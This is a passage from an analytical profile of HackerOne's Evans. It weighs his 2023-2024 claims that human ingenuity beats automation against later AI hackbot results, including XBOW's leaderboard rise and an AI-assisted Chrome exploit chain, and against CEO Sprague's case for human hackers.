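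Security work never runs out, and Evans told SecurityWeek that the field is also "emotionally loaded", which makes burnout a particular risk. At HackerOne, where staff worked remotely, he tried to prevent burnout with flexible hours and weekly online events. He advised his team to stay curious and tenacious, and said a hacker who doesn't find the bug on the first day should come back on the second.

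He holds no security certifications and doesn't look for them first when hiring. Relying on them favours people who can afford them and makes a team less diverse, and he thinks less diverse teams are worse at solving problems. He would rather look at what candidates can do. His own career began that way, with a chemistry degree and open-source code that anyone could inspect.

Nick McKenzie, the CISO of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, told SecurityWeek that he too prefers practical talent and tests candidates hard for it. Their agreement is limited evidence, since both companies make their money from people who prove themselves by finding bugs. Evans could also judge practical skill because he had it himself. A small firm hiring its first security employee often has nobody who can, so a certificate may be a reasonable place to start.

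## What has he said about AI, and how has it held up?

Evans's known remarks on AI all date from October 2023 to November 2024, while he was an executive at HackerOne. Earlier, soon after Log4Shell, Silicon Republic asked him which big technology trends were changing the world. He talked about banks and defence departments starting to work with hackers and didn't mention AI.

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, then became important to HackerOne's business because companies were rushing to build it into their products, which gave hackers a new target, and because hackers could also use it as a tool. In a survey by HackerOne (2023), 55% of hackers expected it to become a top target in the coming years, and 61% planned to use it for hacking tools that would find more vulnerabilities.

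### His remarks, 2023 to 2024

In his first known comment on AI, which accompanied that survey, Evans said that competition was pushing organisations to adopt generative AI, that this was changing the threats they faced, and that they should learn about those threats from hackers. In Techstrong TV's *White Hat Cybersecurity in the Age of AI*, on 6 November 2023, he discussed how hackers were adapting to AI.

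That December he and two of the company's co-founders, Alex Rice and Michiel Prins, gave their predictions for the following year in Enterprise Security Tech's *HackerOne* (2023). Rice called AI a copilot and humans "irreplaceable". Evans wrote mainly about recruitment. He thought the security industry lacked a steady supply of new people from different backgrounds, and that hacking offered a way in to anyone with a computer, technical ability and creativity. He thought generative AI made such people more valuable because it added to the skills a security team needs. As evidence that hackers had those skills, he noted that some had helped write the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, a list of vulnerabilities in large language models.

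His fullest remarks on AI are in his interview with Intelligent CISO, which dates from October 2024 at the latest. Asked for the hot topic in security, he said, "It's AI, of course." He said that a powerful new technology arrives every decade or so and the industry takes a while to understand it. People were still working out how AI would help defenders and attackers. He thought hackers were ahead of everyone else because they try out new technology and show how it can fail. They had already found enough flaws in early AI systems for the industry to sort them into broad categories, and HackerOne's bug bounty had received valid reports of AI bugs. He wanted every company to have a bounty that covers AI bugs.

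That advice has held up well. HackerOne (2025) counted 1,121 customer programmes that covered AI, 270% more than a year earlier. Valid reports of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text an AI system reads, rose by 540%. Hackers clearly had plenty to find, but the growth doesn't show that AI products became less safe, because some of it must come from more companies asking for such reports.

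When SecurityWeek asked Evans about future threats, apparently in 2024, he said it would be easy to name AI or some other new technology, but that he always answers that the biggest threat is "the one that comes out of left field". This is a sensible warning against planning only for whatever is in the news, but it is hard to disprove and doesn't help a CISO decide how much to spend on AI risks.

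His last known remark about AI is also his boldest. In the 7 November 2024 announcement of HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), he said, "Even the most sophisticated automation can't match the ingenuity of human intelligence." He may have said more since then, for example on social media.

Evans said the report "proves how essential human expertise is" in dealing with AI, but its evidence fell short of proof. HackerOne used its vulnerability database and the opinions of customers, 500 security leaders and more than 2,000 hackers. Of the security professionals, 68% thought an unbiased outside review was the most effective way to reduce AI's risks. That figure measures opinion within the industry, and none of the results in the announcement compared people with machines on the same task.

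He knew from his time at Google that machines could find bugs. His 2024 statement went on to mention "the most novel and elusive vulnerabilities", so the fair test is whether AI can find those or devise attacks that exploit them.

### An AI at the top of the leaderboard

HackerOne admitted its first hackbots, AI agents that look for and report vulnerabilities with little or no human help, in February 2025. By late June, a hackbot from the startup XBOW had the highest reputation on HackerOne's US leaderboard, which is based on the number and importance of the vulnerabilities a hacker reports, according to The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025). That August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

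XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down the results of the company's nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports, mostly without fixing the flaws. A further 158 were awaiting a decision. Of the rest, 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were classed as "informative", often because a programme's rules excluded that kind of flaw, and 36 did not apply. XBOW also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, but its own figures contradict this.

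Still, a third of the reports that companies had rated over the previous 90 days were critical or high severity. One was for a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto's product for remote access to company networks, and it affected more than 2,000 machines.

XBOW calls its system fully autonomous, and the AI did find the flaws itself. Automated checks called validators then tested whether each flaw was real, for example by opening the website in a browser to see if the test code had run. But people did a good deal of supporting work. XBOW's engineers built a scoring system to pick promising targets and sorted out some of the bounty programmes' rules by hand. They still made a mistake once, and a programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The security team reviewed every report before sending it, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required this.

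The leaderboard is a poor measure of ingenuity, because it rewards quantity and XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once. A person who spent three months on one brilliant flaw would have ranked far below XBOW. HackerOne co-founder Prins wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that AI could be effective at finding "certain types of vulnerabilities", and that HackerOne would develop separate rankings for individuals and companies.

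Waisman made a much stronger claim, that XBOW had shown AI performing at the highest level of security research. But he also wrote that the tool would free human testers to explore new classes of vulnerability and the application-specific bugs "that matter most". If that work still needed people, Evans's claim still held.

In October 2025, HackerOne announced that autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports. Many of these were probably XBOW's. HackerOne gave no total for comparison and did not explain how much people had helped the agents. It also said that 70% of the researchers it surveyed were using AI tools in their work. So within a year of Evans's statement, it was difficult to separate human ingenuity from automation on his company's platform.

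### Breaking into Chrome in six days

The hardest test so far involved Chrome, whose security team Evans had built. In August 2026 XBOW combined three vulnerabilities in the browser into an attack that could run code on a Windows computer when the user just loaded a web page. The attack got through both sandboxes that Chrome now puts around a page's code. Google fixed all three flaws and paid $250,000, its top reward, The Hacker News reported that October in *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). XBOW says nobody used the flaws against Chrome users.

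Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, built the attack between 2 and 7 August by directing AI agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. XBOW described how the work was divided:

| AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|
| searched Chrome's source code | chose the targets |
| tested ideas | supplied context |
| built demonstrations of the flaws | challenged the agents' results |
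| wrote the first drafts of the exploit | decided which pieces to join |

The attack also had interchangeable parts, with backups ready. When Google turned out to know about one of the bugs already, XBOW saved the attack by replacing that part.

The six days don't include a lot of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete attack on Chrome took two months. The AI charges for the six days came to about $40,000, which doesn't include salaries or the earlier months. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before large language models the same job would have taken a team of four six to nine months. XBOW sells AI testing, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the saving, but the saving would still be very large if the true figure were half his estimate.

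The change was also very recent. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude could write a browser exploit, but the exploit worked only in a test environment with some of the usual defences removed. Claude was not yet combining several vulnerabilities to escape a browser.

Google's Pwnium contest had paid for complete attacks on Chrome, and its winners were among the most inventive hackers in the world. AI agents have now done much of that kind of work. His statement is still defensible if it means that a skilled person adds something a machine lacks, since Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues supplied judgement throughout. But he stated it as a limit on "even the most sophisticated automation", and that claim has held up badly. We can't tell from the Chrome attack how far the agents would have got alone. However, a few days before XBOW built that attack, HackerOne's own chief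 executive had accepted that the most advanced models can find vulnerabilities and put together exploit chains by themselves.

### Sprague's case for human hackers

That chief executive is Kara Sprague, and she makes the concession in an article defending human hackers, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). Her argument is better than Evans's because it doesn't depend on people being cleverer than machines. She argues that if everyone relies on the same few models, everyone will miss the same flaws, and capable attackers will look for those flaws. Running one model a hundred times produces variations on one approach, whereas thousands of independent researchers start from different places.

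Sprague sees a similar danger when a single model writes, reviews and approves code, because it tends to agree with itself. The remedy is an independent check, which could be by a different model, a different method or a person. For example, Google now has one AI agent propose several fixes for a flaw in Chrome. A second agent picks the best one and prepares material to help human developers evaluate it, and other agents help write tests. By Sprague's reasoning, the second agent is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

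In November 2026 Sprague said that AI still tends to miss flaws such as a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval step that someone can bypass, and several harmless-looking features that together let an attacker take over an account. A hacker can recognise such a flaw only by understanding what the business meant to happen. Sprague also told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that adding more models doesn't necessarily bring the variety that adding more people does, especially when the models learned from similar data and examine the same targets.

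This is plausible, but Sprague doesn't measure how much the models' blind spots overlap, or how much people's do. Hackers often find the same things too, as Pedram Amini's experience of buying bugs suggested, and about a fifth of XBOW's reports duplicated earlier ones. HackerOne is well placed to investigate this by comparing what hackbots and people have found in the same programmes.

Sprague's main evidence is that bounty payouts are rising, when they would be falling if AI were pushing people aside. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. But most researchers were already using AI in 2025, so we can't tell from the payouts how much people and AI each contributed. Payouts could also rise simply because companies have more AI products to test. A survey HackerOne published in 2026 is a little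 more helpful. In it, 68% of respondents said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named flaws in business logic, like the refund example, as their fastest-growing category.

AI has also made it easy to send in a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Prins complained about this in 2025. HackerOne responded in 2026 by giving priority to researchers with a record of valid, original reports, so everyone else waits longer. Sprague also expects routine findings to pay less. Both count against Evans's prediction that bounties would open up security careers, because beginners have no record and presumably start with the easier bugs. Sprague answers that the system should let a sharp newcomer climb quickly, but admits that HackerOne will have built "a faster gate" if it gets this wrong.

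HackerOne makes money from both human and AI testing. In November 2024, when Evans praised human ingenuity, HackerOne described itself in press releases as "the leader in human-powered security". By October 2025 it was describing itself as "a global leader in offensive security", and that month SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that HackerOne was previewing Agentic Pentesting, an AI-driven service that would keep "human ingenuity at the core". HackerOne has since introduced h1 Validation, which helps companies cope with the surge of vulnerabilities that AI finds. The view that customers need both people and AI therefore suits HackerOne, Sprague's company, much as Evans's statement did in 2024. XBOW has the opposite bias because its product is the AI.

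Sprague has at least become more careful about predicting the future. In CRN's *HackerOne CEO* (2025), Sprague predicted that ethical hackers would keep a central role "even on a 10-year horizon". Asked in November 2026 how long people would keep their advantage over AI, Sprague declined to give a date.
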